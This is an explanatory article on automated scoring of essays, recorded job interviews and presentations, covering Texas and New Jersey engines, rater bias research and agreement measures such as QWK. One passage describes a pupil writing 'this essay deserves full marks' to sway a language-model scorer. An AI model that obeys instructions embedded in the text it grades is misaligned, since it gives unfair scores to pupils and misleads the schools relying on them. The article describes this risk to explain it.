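# Automated scoring of essays, job interviews and presentations, and its fairness to different groups

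## What is scored, who uses the scores, and how the systems work in outline

Automated scoring means using a computer to score a performance, such as an essay in a state test, a job applicant's recorded answers, or a practice talk given to a webcam. Researchers first scored essays by computer in the 1960s, and a large admissions test adopted the technique in 1999. Software for job interviews and presentations came into use later. Some scores help decide who graduates from high school or reaches the next round of hiring, while others only guide a learner's practice. When a score affects such a decision, it matters whether the computer is as accurate for a pupil still learning English, or an applicant with a strong accent, as it is for everyone else.

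### How one essay gets its score

Preparation for scoring the typed essays in New Jersey's spring 2026 English test began the previous autumn, as state officials explained in Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. Pupils took practice tests in October and November, and human raters scored their answers. Raters score performances either to decide a result or to supply examples for a computer. They use a rubric, which is a written description of what earns each score.

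The scored practice answers make up a training set, a collection of examples paired with raters' scores. Cambium Assessment, which runs the tests, uses this set to build its scoring engine. A traditional engine first turns each essay into features, which are properties a computer can measure, such as word count or average sentence length. The program gives each feature a weight, then adjusts the weights until the weighted total comes as close as possible to the raters' scores across the training set. Engineers call this adjustment "learning", and the finished formula is the trained model. Some newer engines derive their own features from the text instead of counting ones that a programmer chose, but developers still fit them to raters' scores.

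So the model predicts the score that a rater would have given. It has no separate access to good writing.

Developers then test the model on a second set of essays that raters have scored but that were not used in training. Rudner, Garcia and Welch (2005), in *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System*, did this for the GMAT, the admissions test for business schools. For each essay question, they supplied about 270 scored essays for training and withheld the scores of 500 more for the test. If the model's scores are close enough to the raters' scores, it goes on to score new essays.

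In New Jersey, the engine sends answers that look "unusual" or "borderline" to human raters, and Cambium's proposal to the state assumed that people would score about 25% of all responses. Students pass the state's high school exit exam if their score reaches a set mark. Employers can similarly set a benchmark below which the system rejects applicants automatically, or they can give the score to a recruiter who then decides.

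A large language model shortens this chain. Developers train these models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on an enormous body of writing for no particular task. The user gives the model the rubric, the essay and an instruction to return a score, and it can do so without a training set of scored essays. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, point out that most researchers still judge these models by how closely their scores match human ones, although human raters disagree among themselves.

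### Essays, recorded interviews and presentations

Essays have been scored automatically for longer than interviews or presentations, and a lot can depend on the scores. In Texas, essay scores count towards results on the state's tests, which help determine the A-to-F grades the state gives schools and districts. The Texas Tribune reported in 2024 that when a campus fails five years in a row, the state's education commissioner must close it or appoint managers to replace the elected school board. High school pupils commonly use the same tests to meet a graduation requirement, but a low score doesn't affect the grades or progress of pupils in grades 3 to 8. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that after the Dallas school district had essays rescored, some pupils got out of remedial English, one gained room for an advanced class,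 and another moved to a simpler track towards graduation.

Universities are the other large users, through admissions tests such as the GMAT, the GRE for graduate study and the TOEFL for applicants whose first language is not English. ETS, the company behind the GRE and the TOEFL, has used its essay engine, e-rater, alongside human raters on both. It has also put e-rater into Criterion, a practice service in which pupils revise their drafts using the engine's feedback. Errors have much more serious consequences in state and admissions tests, where a wrong score can stand unless somebody asks for a second reading. In Criterion, a wrong score misdirects some of a pupil's effort, and a teacher is at hand to notice the mistake.

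Recorded interviews are used almost entirely in hiring. The applicant records answers to set questions on an online platform, with no interviewer present. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes these interviews as replacing face-to-face ones, with AI now widely used to assess the answers. Since about 2025 employers have also been buying "AI interviewers", which hold a conversation by chat, voice or video and can ask follow-up questions. *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (2026), from SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, reports that demand is strongest in frontline, campus and early-career hiring, where one campaign can bring thousands of applicants. The score usually represents hirability, a judgment of how suitable a person is to hire. Because scoring happens early in the process, a low score can end an application before the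 applicant has spoken to a person.

Presentation scoring is the smallest of the three fields and is mostly used for practice. *A Survey of Automated Presentation Coaching* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 systems that coach or assess spoken English. Together they cover the pronunciation of individual sounds, syllable stress, the melody and rhythm of speech, pacing, and whether the speaker covered what is on the slides, but no single system covers all of these. PresentCoach (2025) generates a model video of the talk from the speaker's slides and compares the speaker's recording with it. Speakers normally use such scores only to prepare for their next rehearsal. Of the 15, the closest to high-stakes presentation scoring is a system that scores the spontaneous speech of non-native speakers in language tests.

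### From punched cards to language models

Ellis Page taught high school English in the early 1950s and remembered spending weekends with a box of papers to grade, which the mathematics teachers did not have (Viadero, 1995, *Making the Grade*). He began Project Essay Grade (PEG) at the University of Connecticut in December 1964 and was publishing results by 1966. Clerks typed the essays of 272 pupils onto punched cards, and at least four teachers judged each essay independently. The computer measured 30 features of the essays, including the number of commas, the presence of a title and the average word length. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gave the weights for these features that best predicted the teachers' ratings.

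*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) distinguished between the qualities that human judges care about, such as an apt choice of words, and countable features that tend to accompany them, such as the share of uncommon words. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, average word length correlated with teachers' ratings at 0.51, and essay length at 0.32. All 30 features together reached 0.71, though the program largely ignored word order. Page then trained the formula on half of the essays and used it on the other half. Under the title "Which One is the Computer?", he printed a table of how well five judges agreed, four of them teachers and one the computer. Every pair correlated between 0.44 and 0.61, and readers could not tell from the figures which judge was the computer.

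The project then stopped for years because pupils wrote by hand and schools had no computers. Page resumed it in the 1990s, when ETS supplied 1,314 essays from an exam for licensing teachers. PEG trained on 1,014 of them. Its scores on the other 300 correlated at 0.88 with the average of six raters, better than pairs or trios of raters did. A high school student in Connecticut got a high score for a grammatical essay arguing that an outdoor recreation club was too dangerous because of rabid aardvarks, and sharks and tsunamis in the swimming pools. Page advised that at least one person look at every essay the computer graded.

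The testing companies followed that advice at first. The GMAT became the first large-scale test with machine-scored essays when it adopted e-rater in 1999, replacing one of two human raters. If the human and machine scores were far apart, another person resolved the difference. IntelliMetric, an engine Vantage Learning first developed in 1998, replaced e-rater on the GMAT in 2006. It tagged more than 500 features of language and grammar, compared with the 30 that PEG had counted.

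In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, offered $100,000 for software that could reliably grade essays in state tests, arguing that slow and expensive hand scoring was pushing schools towards multiple-choice questions. That April, a month before it named the winners, the foundation published a report in which engines from companies and nonprofits already in the education market reproduced human scores. *Hewlett Automated-Essay-Grader Winners Announced* (Quillen, 2012) notes that the 11 members of the winning teams came from fields such as particle physics and data analysis, and that none had a background in education. They did not need one, because the competition's task was to predict scores that raters had already assigned.

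During the 2010s, companies such as HireVue sold employers platforms for recorded interviews and added software that scored the answers. Language models came into use for scoring after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Li and colleagues found three studies of essay scoring with these models from 2023, 31 from 2024, and 31 from the first eight months of 2025. Half of the 65 tested GPT-4, and most used essays in English. State testing programs have been slower to adopt them. Officials in New Jersey and Texas have stressed that their scoring engines do not use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

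### How widely schools and employers use automated scoring

*Is It Fair and Accurate for AI to Grade Standardized Tests?* (Tamez-Robledo, 2024) cites a 2019 investigation that found at least 21 American states scoring students' written answers by machine. New Jersey is an example of how the human share of scoring has shrunk. Around 2016, the state had one person and one machine score each piece of writing, with a second person to settle large disagreements. In 2025, the machine alone scored about 90% of essays. When Texas introduced its scoring engine, it had people rescore a quarter of the answers. The state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 the year before, and to save $15 million to $20 million a year.

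The use of automated scoring in hiring is harder to measure, because surveys tend to group interview scoring with other recruiting software. In a December 2025 SHRM survey of more than 1,700 human resources professionals, 39% worked in organizations that used AI somewhere in human resources (60% among the largest employers), and 27% worked in organizations that used it in recruiting. The recruiting figure includes reading résumés, scheduling interviews and placing advertisements, so the share scoring interviews was presumably a good deal lower. HR.com, a publisher for the profession, found in *Future of Recruitment Technologies 2025-26* (2025) that 31% of organizations used video interviewing of any kind and 37% did not use AI in recruitment at all.

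Vendors report much higher numbers. A poll by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, found that 52% of employers already use AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). Part of the difference may be that the poll is almost a year newer than SHRM's and use has been growing, but Greenhouse has an interest in the result, so the independent surveys are safer to rely on. Among British employers of students and graduates, people still do nearly all the live assessing. *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment* (2025), from the Institute of Student Employers, reports that in-person interviews, group tasks and role plays were 94% to 100% fully human.

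### One standard for everyone, or one prejudice

The case for automated scoring has always rested partly on the inconsistency of human scorers. Page called human judgments "notoriously unstable" as measurements, and pointed out that two raters' scores for the same essays typically correlate at only 0.50 or 0.60. A pupil's result therefore depends partly on who reads the essay, and an applicant's on which recruiter is available. A fixed formula gives the same essay the same score every time. Sellers of AI interviewers similarly promise that every qualified applicant can be interviewed and assessed with the same rubric, whereas a recruiter has time for only a few. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (2026) suggests that consistency across many conversations may help AI find the right applicants.

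Critics worry that automated scoring may apply flawed standards consistently. Rocio Raña, whose company makes language assessments for bilingual children, told Tamez-Robledo that the writing used to train such programs comes mostly from people who are monolingual, white and middle-class, and that the programs work against anyone who departs from that norm. Johnny Campbell, who runs a training company for recruiters, told SHRM that AI "doesn't fix broken interviewing" but scales it.

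Both sides are describing the same property, which is that a single model applies the same weights to every essay in the state. If those weights lower the score for a phrase common among one group of pupils, they lower it for every pupil who uses it. Six thousand temporary scorers each have their own habits, and a harsh or prejudiced one affects only the essays they score. In Massachusetts in 2025, faults in automated scoring led to 1,400 incorrect results on the state's tests. But a fault in a single model is also easier to find than prejudice scattered among thousands of people, because anyone with access to the model can change one phrase in an essay, run it again and see whether the score changes.

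## The human ratings that the systems learn from

A human rating is a score that a rater gives to an item in the training set, and engineers call collecting these scores annotation. Raters work under very different conditions. Texas trains its essay raters and gives them a qualifying test. For a widely used set of interview-style videos, about 2,500 strangers paid over the internet chose which of two people they would rather invite to a job interview.

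### Raters on a state essay test

*Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (Texas Education Agency, 2023) describes the Texas procedure for STAAR, the state's set of school tests. The state first tries out each new question on pupils. Educators then meet to choose "anchor responses" from the trial, real answers that clearly illustrate each score in the rubric. They agree on a score for each anchor and discuss the reasons, and future raters study the notes from this discussion. For the longer English essays, the rubric gives up to three points for developing and organizing ideas and up to two for language conventions, such as grammar and spelling.

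Raters study the anchors, score practice sets that come with explanations, and then take a qualification set. Anyone who fails it cannot score. The engine trains on the ratings of the trial answers, and the agency requires its scores on other answers to agree with raters' scores as often as raters agree with one another.

Testing programs also use double scoring, in which two scorers judge the same answer independently. This shows how consistent the scorers are and lets the program correct mistakes. The GMAT and New Jersey brought in another person to settle large disagreements. In Texas, when both a rater and the engine score an answer, the rater's score stands. Raters there score all the Spanish answers without an engine.

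Essay raters see only the text, not the writer's face or voice, though a name, a topic or a grammatical habit may hint at who wrote it.

### Strangers judging interviews

Interview raters have no school curriculum to mark against, and they see and hear the person. *Automated Analysis and Prediction of Job Interview Performance* (Naim, Tanveer and colleagues, 2015) uses 138 recorded practice interviews of 69 MIT students, all native English speakers, who were looking for internships. Two experienced career counselors asked everyone the same five questions, beginning with "So please tell me about yourself", and gave no job description.

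The counselors also rated the students, but the researchers did not train on those ratings because the counselors had coached the students between two rounds of interviews, which might have biased their ratings. Instead, the researchers hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. From 25 candidates they chose the ten who agreed best with the counselors on five test videos, and nine finished the job. The raters could pause and replay each interview. They answered 16 questions about it on a seven-point scale, including how likely the student was to be hired (a hirability rating). Most of the questions were one line long, with no description of what separates a 3 from a 5. The raters agreed fairly well about engagement and friendliness but poorly about stress and authenticity.

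The researchers combined the nine ratings with a weighted average. Their program estimates a consensus score for each video, measures how far each rater tends to be from the consensus, gives more weight to closer raters, and repeats these steps until the scores stabilize.

The ChaLearn "First Impressions" video collection is much larger, but its ratings are much less thorough. *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) describes 10,000 clips, averaging about 15 seconds, cut from more than 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. A Mechanical Turk rater saw two clips side by side and chose which person seemed more friendly, authentic, organized, comfortable and imaginative. The last question was "Who would you rather invite for a job interview?" The raters judged more than 320,000 pairs, each by only one rater.

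Training the system requires a score for each clip, so the researchers converted the raters' choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a statistical method that assigns every clip a strength. If two clips have strengths a and b, the model predicts that raters will choose the first with probability a ÷ (a + b), so a clip of strength 3 should be chosen over a clip of strength 1 three times in four. A program finds the strengths that make the actual choices most likely and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Each clip is scored separately, so one speaker can have several different scores, according to *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019).

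Since no two raters had judged the same pair, Escalante and colleagues asked 12 people to judge the same 100 pairs. They measured disagreement on a scale where 0 means that everyone made the same choice and 1 means that the choices were evenly spread. The average was 0.72 for "organized" and 0.85 for "imaginative", so the raters agreed more than they would have by chance but were far from consensus. The five personality scores together accounted for 91% of the variation in the score for inviting someone to interview, so that score added little to the first impressions of personality. Escalante and colleagues wanted such models to help expose biased human assessors and warned against using them to turn applicants away.

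### Measuring how far two raters agree

Exact agreement is the share of performances to which two scorers give the same score. It opens the list of evaluation metrics in Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*. Suppose two raters, A and B, score ten essays from 0 to 5 (the scores are invented):

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
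| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Rater B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.7 |

The two raters give the same score to six of the ten essays, so exact agreement is 60%. This measure is easy to understand but crude. It counts a two-point difference the same as a one-point difference, and a rater who gave every essay a 3 without reading it would still match A on four of the ten.

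Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with both problems. It compares the disagreement between two scorers with the disagreement that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² × O(i, j)] ÷ [Σ (i − j)² × E(i, j)]

Here i is a score from A, j is a score from B, and each sum runs over every combination of the two. O(i, j) is the number of essays that received i from A and j from B. E(i, j) is the number expected if each rater gave the same scores but assigned them to essays at random. It equals the number of times A gave i, multiplied by the number of times B gave j, divided by the number of essays. For example, A gave four 3s and B gave two 5s, so the expected number of essays with a 3 from A and a 5 from B is 4 × 2 ÷ 10 = 0.8. The table has one such essay, essay 10, and its weight is (3 − 5)² = 4.

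The top sum adds up the squared differences in the table, which gives 7. A quicker way to get the bottom sum is to add the average of A's squared scores (10.2) to the average of B's squared scores (12.3), then subtract twice the product of A's and B's average scores (2 × 3.0 × 3.3 = 19.8). This gives 2.7 per essay, or 27 for all ten. QWK is therefore 1 − 7/27, or about 0.74.

Essay 10 accounts for more than half of the disagreement. If rater B had given it a 4, exact agreement would still be 60%, but QWK would rise to 0.83. The rater who gives every essay a 3 has a QWK of 0.

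The standardized mean difference (SMD) measures how much more generous one scorer is than the other on average. It is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of their variances. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 1.20 for A's scores and 1.41 for B's, so the standard deviation is 1.14. The SMD is 0.3 ÷ 1.14 = 0.26, so B scores about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than A. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, and the lazy rater would get a perfect 0 against A, so the SMD is of little use without a measure of agreement.

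### What averaging removes and what it keeps

One can think of a rating as the sum of the performance's real merit, the rater's own quirk, and any prejudice that all the raters share. Averaging over several raters reduces the effect of the quirks. If the quirks typically amount to 0.9 of a point and are independent of one another, the average of nine raters will typically be off by 0.9 ÷ √9 = 0.3. But if all the raters take half a point off for a foreign accent, their average will be half a point too low, whether there are nine of them or ninety.

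Measures of agreement cannot reveal a prejudice that both raters share either, and may even improve because of it. Suppose that the pupils who wrote essays 1 to 5 in the table, half of the group, are still learning English, and that both raters now unfairly take an extra point off each of those essays. The differences between the raters and the exact agreement stay the same. But QWK improves from 0.74 to 0.86 and the SMD from 0.26 to 0.19, because the scores are now more spread out and the same disagreements are smaller by comparison.

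Selecting or weighting raters by how well they agree can make bias in the ratings worse. If four out of five raters unfairly take off a point and the fifth does not, a plain average is 0.8 points too low. A weighted average like the one in the MIT study gives the fifth rater less influence, and a rule that removes outliers would drop the only fair rater.

The remedy is to choose raters who are unlikely to share a prejudice. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, recommend choosing a diverse panel, training raters to a common standard, checking their agreement and removing outliers. Removing outliers can work against diversity if the outliers are the raters who see a group differently.

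Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal followed most of this advice in *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (2020). They work for Aspiring Minds, which sells interview scoring, and had 5,845 recorded answers from 810 jobseekers in the United States, India, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. Their 31 raters were recruiters, trainers or people with a background in workplace psychology. Nine were white, nine Asian, nine African American and four from other groups. Each rating scale had a rubric and a "can't say" option, so raters didn't have to guess.

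Every prospective rater scored 50 trial videos, and the researchers removed raters whose scores correlated poorly with the others' and differed from them by more than a point on average. In the trial, adding raters beyond the fifth barely made a video's average score steadier. The researchers then had seven people rate each video, removed outliers again, and averaged the remaining five or more ratings. Raters' scores correlated at 0.62 for confidence and 0.67 for engagement.

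Singhania and colleagues interpret this agreement as a consensus across cultures, and it is better evidence of one than agreement within a single group would be. But they had already removed the raters who disagreed, and they report agreement only for the panel as a whole. They do not report whether white and African American raters gave African American applicants the same scores, which would directly test for a shared prejudice.

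### Evidence that raters are biased

A difference between two groups' average ratings does not prove bias, because the performances may differ too. The cleanest experiments hold the performance fixed and change only what the rater believes about the person. Quinn (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, did this with 1,549 American teachers. Each read a short piece in a child's handwriting, supposedly by a second-grade boy, about his weekend. The piece was the same for every teacher except for the name of the boy's brother, which was either Dashawn, a name that suggests a Black family, or Connor.

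The teachers first placed the piece on a seven-step scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what the steps meant. About 35% of those who read the Connor version rated it at grade level or above, compared with about 30% for Dashawn, a gap of 4.7 percentage points before rounding. The gap was about 8 points among white teachers, while teachers of color showed no evidence of bias. Neither a test of unconscious associations nor a question about warmth towards each race predicted which teachers would mark Dashawn down.

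If about half of the teachers received each version, the gap of 4.7 points is roughly twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. That alone is modest evidence, but other experiments on exam and essay grading have typically also found discrimination against minority pupils.

In the Brookings Institution working paper *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) collected ratings from 926 people in the United States, recruited on Mechanical Turk, and 1,133 people in India with experience in human resources. Each person rated three interviews, drawn at random from the same 100 interviews with Indian applicants and presented as text, sound or video. They rated how likely they would be to hire each applicant on a scale of 1 to 7, and also filled in questionnaires about their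 own outlook.

In both the United States and India, raters who trusted their feelings gave higher scores, as did raters who always sought the best option rather than one that was good enough. Strongly patriotic raters in the United States gave lower scores, as did raters in India who strongly supported women's rights.

Most of these findings concern differences in how generous raters are to everyone. Averaging can largely remove those differences if each applicant gets a mixture of raters. The findings are weaker evidence of prejudice against a group. Differences between countries could also reflect profession, since only the Indian raters were required to have worked in human resources. Only 317 of them passed the survey's attention checks, although the results were similar with and without the rest. The paper is inconsistent on whether Americans who were good with numbers scored higher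 or lower. Two of the researchers worked for Aspiring Minds, which supplied the interviews and had the chance to review the paper.

Slight preferences among the people who rated the ChaLearn videos grew larger when researchers converted their choices into scores for training data. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues, 2020) compares the original choices with the scores. In pairs of one Black and one white speaker, raters invited the white speaker to interview 53.0% of the time. After the conversion, the white speaker had the higher score in 56.8% of those pairs and the Black speaker in 41.4%, with the rest tied. The gap grew from 6 points to more than 15. Between men and women, a gap of 3.6 points in women's favor grew to 8.9.

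The likely reason is the same as with averaging. A single choice is mostly noise, which pulls the percentages towards 50–50. Pooling many choices into a score reduces the noise, so the preference shows more clearly. Earlier researchers, whose work *First Impressions* (2018) summarizes, had concluded that gender mattered more than ethnicity in these ratings. Jacques Junior and colleagues found that ethnicity mattered more whenever one of the two speakers was Black. Since 86% of the people in the collection are white, an analysis of all the clips together can easily understate a disadvantage for the few Black speakers.

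Raters also preferred more attractive faces, most strongly when both speakers were women, and tended to favor older men and younger women. Nobody held the performance fixed in these videos the way Quinn did, so some of the preference could reflect what the speakers said or how they said it. That explanation is less convincing for the preference for attractive faces.

### Clear rubrics and structured questions

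Defenders of human scoring reply that vague instructions leave room for prejudice and that precise ones remove it. Quinn's experiment is the best evidence for this. After using the grade-level scale, the same teachers rated the same piece with a four-step rubric that asked only how well the writer recounted an event, from "fails to recount an event" to "provides a well-elaborated recount of an event". About 37% gave each version one of the top two ratings, and the gap nearly disappeared.

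Quinn's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, in Education Next, gives several reasons for caution about this result. The rubric had fewer steps than the scale, which might make a gap harder to detect. The teachers were not grading their own pupils and had no time limit. With this number of teachers, the experiment could also have missed a remaining gap of two or three points. On the other hand, the teachers had no training in the rubric, and earlier research suggests that rubrics do not make grading more reliable without it. Texas gives its raters training and anchor responses, so its procedure ought to do at least as well, but nobody ran Quinn's comparison on Texas raters.

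The equivalent for interviews is to ask every applicant the same questions in the same order. Teodorescu and colleagues cite research from 1994 in which these structured interviews selected staff better than unstructured ones, though this is less direct evidence about prejudice. Their own experiment suggests that identical questions are not enough, because the applicants all answered the same kind of structured interview and the scores still depended on who was rating. The raters had only a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" to hire, which is much closer to Quinn's vague scale than to the rubric. Structured interviews also need a rubric for scoring the answers.

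A rubric also limits what the rater judges. Quinn's rubric left out spelling and grammar. The Texas rubric gives two of its five points to language conventions, and a rater who applies it without prejudice will still give lower scores to pupils learning English if they make more errors.

### When a language model scores from the rubric

A school or employer that scores with a large language model may supply only a few rated examples, or none. Prejudice among local raters then cannot enter the scores through a large training set. Human judgment still influences the model, because people wrote the text it learned from and developers usually adjust it afterwards using people's opinions of its answers.

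The wording of the rubric matters more when a language model scores without examples, because the rubric's text is all it has. Trained raters learn from anchors where one score ends and the next begins, and a scoring engine learns this from hundreds of rated essays. In Singhania and colleagues' rubric for engagement, the top, middle and bottom levels have full descriptions, but the two levels in between are described only as "In between these two levels". During a trial round, the researchers could check how human raters interpreted those two levels, but a model interprets them based on whatever it learned in training.

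Adding a few examples helps set the boundaries between scores, but it gives each example a lot of influence. In the GMAT test described earlier, one unfair score among 270 training essays would have had little effect. If a teacher gives the model five sample essays and the only one by an English learner is scored a point too low, the model has no other English learner's essay to offset the error.

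Averaging nine scores from the same model is no substitute for using nine human raters. The average reduces the random variation between the model's answers, but it does not remove any bias the model has.

Developers also still need human ratings to test the model, so prejudiced ratings can distort the evaluation even when the model was not trained on them. In the example with ten essays, suppose that rater A takes the extra point off English learners and B is a language model that does not. Exact agreement drops from 60% to 20%, and QWK is 0.67, compared with 0.86 when both scorers shared the prejudice. A developer choosing between a prejudiced and an unprejudiced model by QWK alone would pick the prejudiced one.

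## How a machine scores an essay

### Adding up measured features

Traditional engines such as ETS's e-rater still score an essay with a weighted sum of its features, as Ellis Page's program did, but e-rater's features are closer to what a teacher looks for. They include the rate of errors in grammar, word usage, spelling and punctuation, the length and rarity of the words, and the number and average length of the essay's parts, such as the introduction, each main point and the conclusion. The program finds many grammatical errors by flagging word pairs, such as "this books", that rarely appear in edited text.

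The measurements come in different units, so developers restate each one as a number of standard deviations above or below the average training essay. The formula multiplies each result by its weight and adds the products to the average score. Suppose that the average is 3.2 on a six-point scale and that an essay has these measurements (all the numbers are invented):

| Feature | Measurement | Weight | Contribution |
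|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | +1.0 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| Average length of parts | +0.5 | 0.30 | +0.15 |
| Rate of errors | +2.0 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Vocabulary | −1.0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

The total is 3.2 − 0.10 = 3.1, which rounds to 3. With an average number of errors, the same essay would total 3.6 and round to 4.

The method's main advantage is that anyone who has the weights can trace a score in this way. Tracing a score also shows what the formula rewards. The number of parts multiplied by their average length is the length of the essay, so a pupil who writes more gains on both measures. Nothing in the table measures whether what the pupil writes is true, which is why an essay about rabid aardvarks could score well.

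### Training a neural network on rated essays

With a neural network, developers don't need a list of features. The program splits the essay into words or pieces of words and replaces each piece with a list of several hundred numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which recalculates every list using the lists around it. The numbers for "bank" therefore differ between an essay about rivers and an essay about money. Word order also affects the result.

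The last layer produces one raw number for each possible score. Suppose the possible scores are 0, 1 and 2, and the raw numbers are 0, 0.92 and 0.41. The program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number, which gives about 1, 2.5 and 1.5, and divides each result by their sum, 5. This gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the model's probabilities for the three scores.

In training, the program compares these probabilities with the score that a rater gave. If the rater gave a 1, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability for a 1, here −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The program adjusts every weight in the network, often millions of them, slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over all the training essays many times. Developers generally start with a network already trained on a huge amount of ordinary text, usually by filling in missing words, and continue its training on rated essays.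 A few thousand essays can then be enough.

Nobody can work out the reasons for a score by inspecting a model's millions of weights. Training also favors any pattern that helps predict the raters' scores, whether or not it is in the rubric.

### Giving a large language model the rubric

A large language model scores an essay from a prompt, a block of text containing the rubric, the essay and an instruction to return a score. The prompt can also include the essay question and any reading passage. The model continues this text one piece at a time. At each step it computes probabilities for the possible next pieces, much as the neural network does for scores, and the program uses them to pick one. The score is the number that appears in the output where the score is expected.

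The same essay can get a 2 on one run and a 3 on the next because the program may pick at random among likely pieces of text. To reduce this variation, developers can make the program always pick the most likely piece, or average the scores from several runs. They can also have it give reasons before the score. These reasons read like a teacher's comments, but they may not be what produced the score.

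A model that has only the rubric may use the scale differently from the raters, for example by giving half a point less on average. Developers can add rated examples to the prompt, compare the model's scores with the raters' on a few hundred essays and shift them to match, or train the model further on rated essays. After enough of that training, the method is hardly different from the neural network, and the model learns whatever tendencies the raters shared.

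This method gives the model the scoring instructions and the essay as one stretch of text, so a pupil may be able to affect the score by writing a sentence such as "this essay deserves full marks". This kind of attack is new, because a formula that counts errors would treat that sentence like any other.

### The Texas engine, step by step

The engine that scores Texas's school tests is unusually well documented. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9,690,388 written answers from that season's reading and language arts tests. About a third were essays, one for each of grades 3 to 8 and the high school courses English I and English II. The others were short answers worth one or two points, in which pupils rewrote a sentence or answered a question about a passage. The engine alone determined 71.8% of the scores, and people determined the rest.

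Cambium Assessment, which built the engine, trained it twice. It first used trial answers from earlier years, so that the engine was ready when testing opened on April 7. Meanwhile, raters scored a random sample of the new answers. A few days after testing closed, Cambium retrained every model on part of that sample and rescored all the answers. For each question, it used 70% of the selected answers to fit the models, 15% to combine them and 15% to test the result. Two raters had agreed on most of the selected answers, so the models were trained on fewer doubtful cases.

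State officials have said that the engine isn't like ChatGPT because it does not "learn" from one response to the next. That is accurate for the scoring, but the final engine did learn from that spring's pupils through the retraining. Kelly Kovacs, a school district's chief academic officer, doubted the distinction, saying "It's hard to imagine how it's not artificial intelligence," according to San Antonio Report.

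The engine uses measures of writing quality (grammar, spelling, sentence variety, paragraphing) and features that represent the essay's meaning. Two raters read every essay sent for human scoring, and the state adds their scores together. The maximum reported scores are therefore 6 for ideas and 4 for conventions, double the rubric's 3 and 2. If the raters differ by more than a point, the state doubles an expert's score instead.

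Cambium copied this arrangement. For each part of the rubric, one model predicts the first rater's score and a separate model predicts the second rater's. Each gives a probability for every possible score, and a fixed rule combines them. Suppose the conventions models give these probabilities for scores of 0, 1 and 2:

- first model: 0.2, 0.5, 0.3
- second model: 0.1, 0.6, 0.3

The rule works out the probability of each total from 0 to 4 by multiplying the probabilities for every pair of scores that adds up to it:

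| Total | Pairs of scores | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.09 |

The most likely total is 2, so the essay gets 2 out of 4 for conventions. The pupil sees only that score, although a total of 3 was nearly as likely and the models' probabilities imply a 61% chance of a total other than 2.

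Adding two models' scores together can cancel some of their errors. On the seventh-grade essay, the raters' conventions scores averaged about 0.97. The first model averaged 0.90. The second averaged 1.15, too far from the raters' average to meet the agency's limit. The models' combined score averaged 2.03, compared with 1.93 for the raters' combined score, and that difference was well within the limit.

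### Automatic zeros and the answers sent to people

Before any of this matters, the engine checks each answer for signs that something is wrong with it and attaches a "condition code" if it finds any. There are nine codes. Six of them give the answer a zero without any person reading it:

| Reason for an automatic zero | Share of essays |
|---|---|
| Fewer than nine words | 4.7% |
| At least 80% copied from the passage, question or directions | 3.9% |
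| A refusal, such as "I don't know" | 1.1% |
| Blank | 0.2% |
| Longer than 30 characters and mainly in Spanish | 0.1% |
| Mostly the same text repeated | 0.0% |

About 10% of the essays, roughly 320,000, received zeros under these codes. The share was 16% in third grade and 7% in seventh. For short answers, it was under 2%. The Spanish rule applies only to the English version of the test, since raters score the Spanish version.

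The other three codes send the answer to an expert rater. One marks answers full of words that were absent from the training essays. Another marks odd scores, such as when the two models' scores differ by more than a point or a very short essay gets a good score. The last is a statistical guess that a rater would have given the answer a code. Experts gave a zero to nearly every essay with unfamiliar words, and the agency is considering whether people need to see those. Of the 7,496 fifth-grade essays with odd scores, a third got a zero for ideas from the experts, and the rest got scores across the whole scale.

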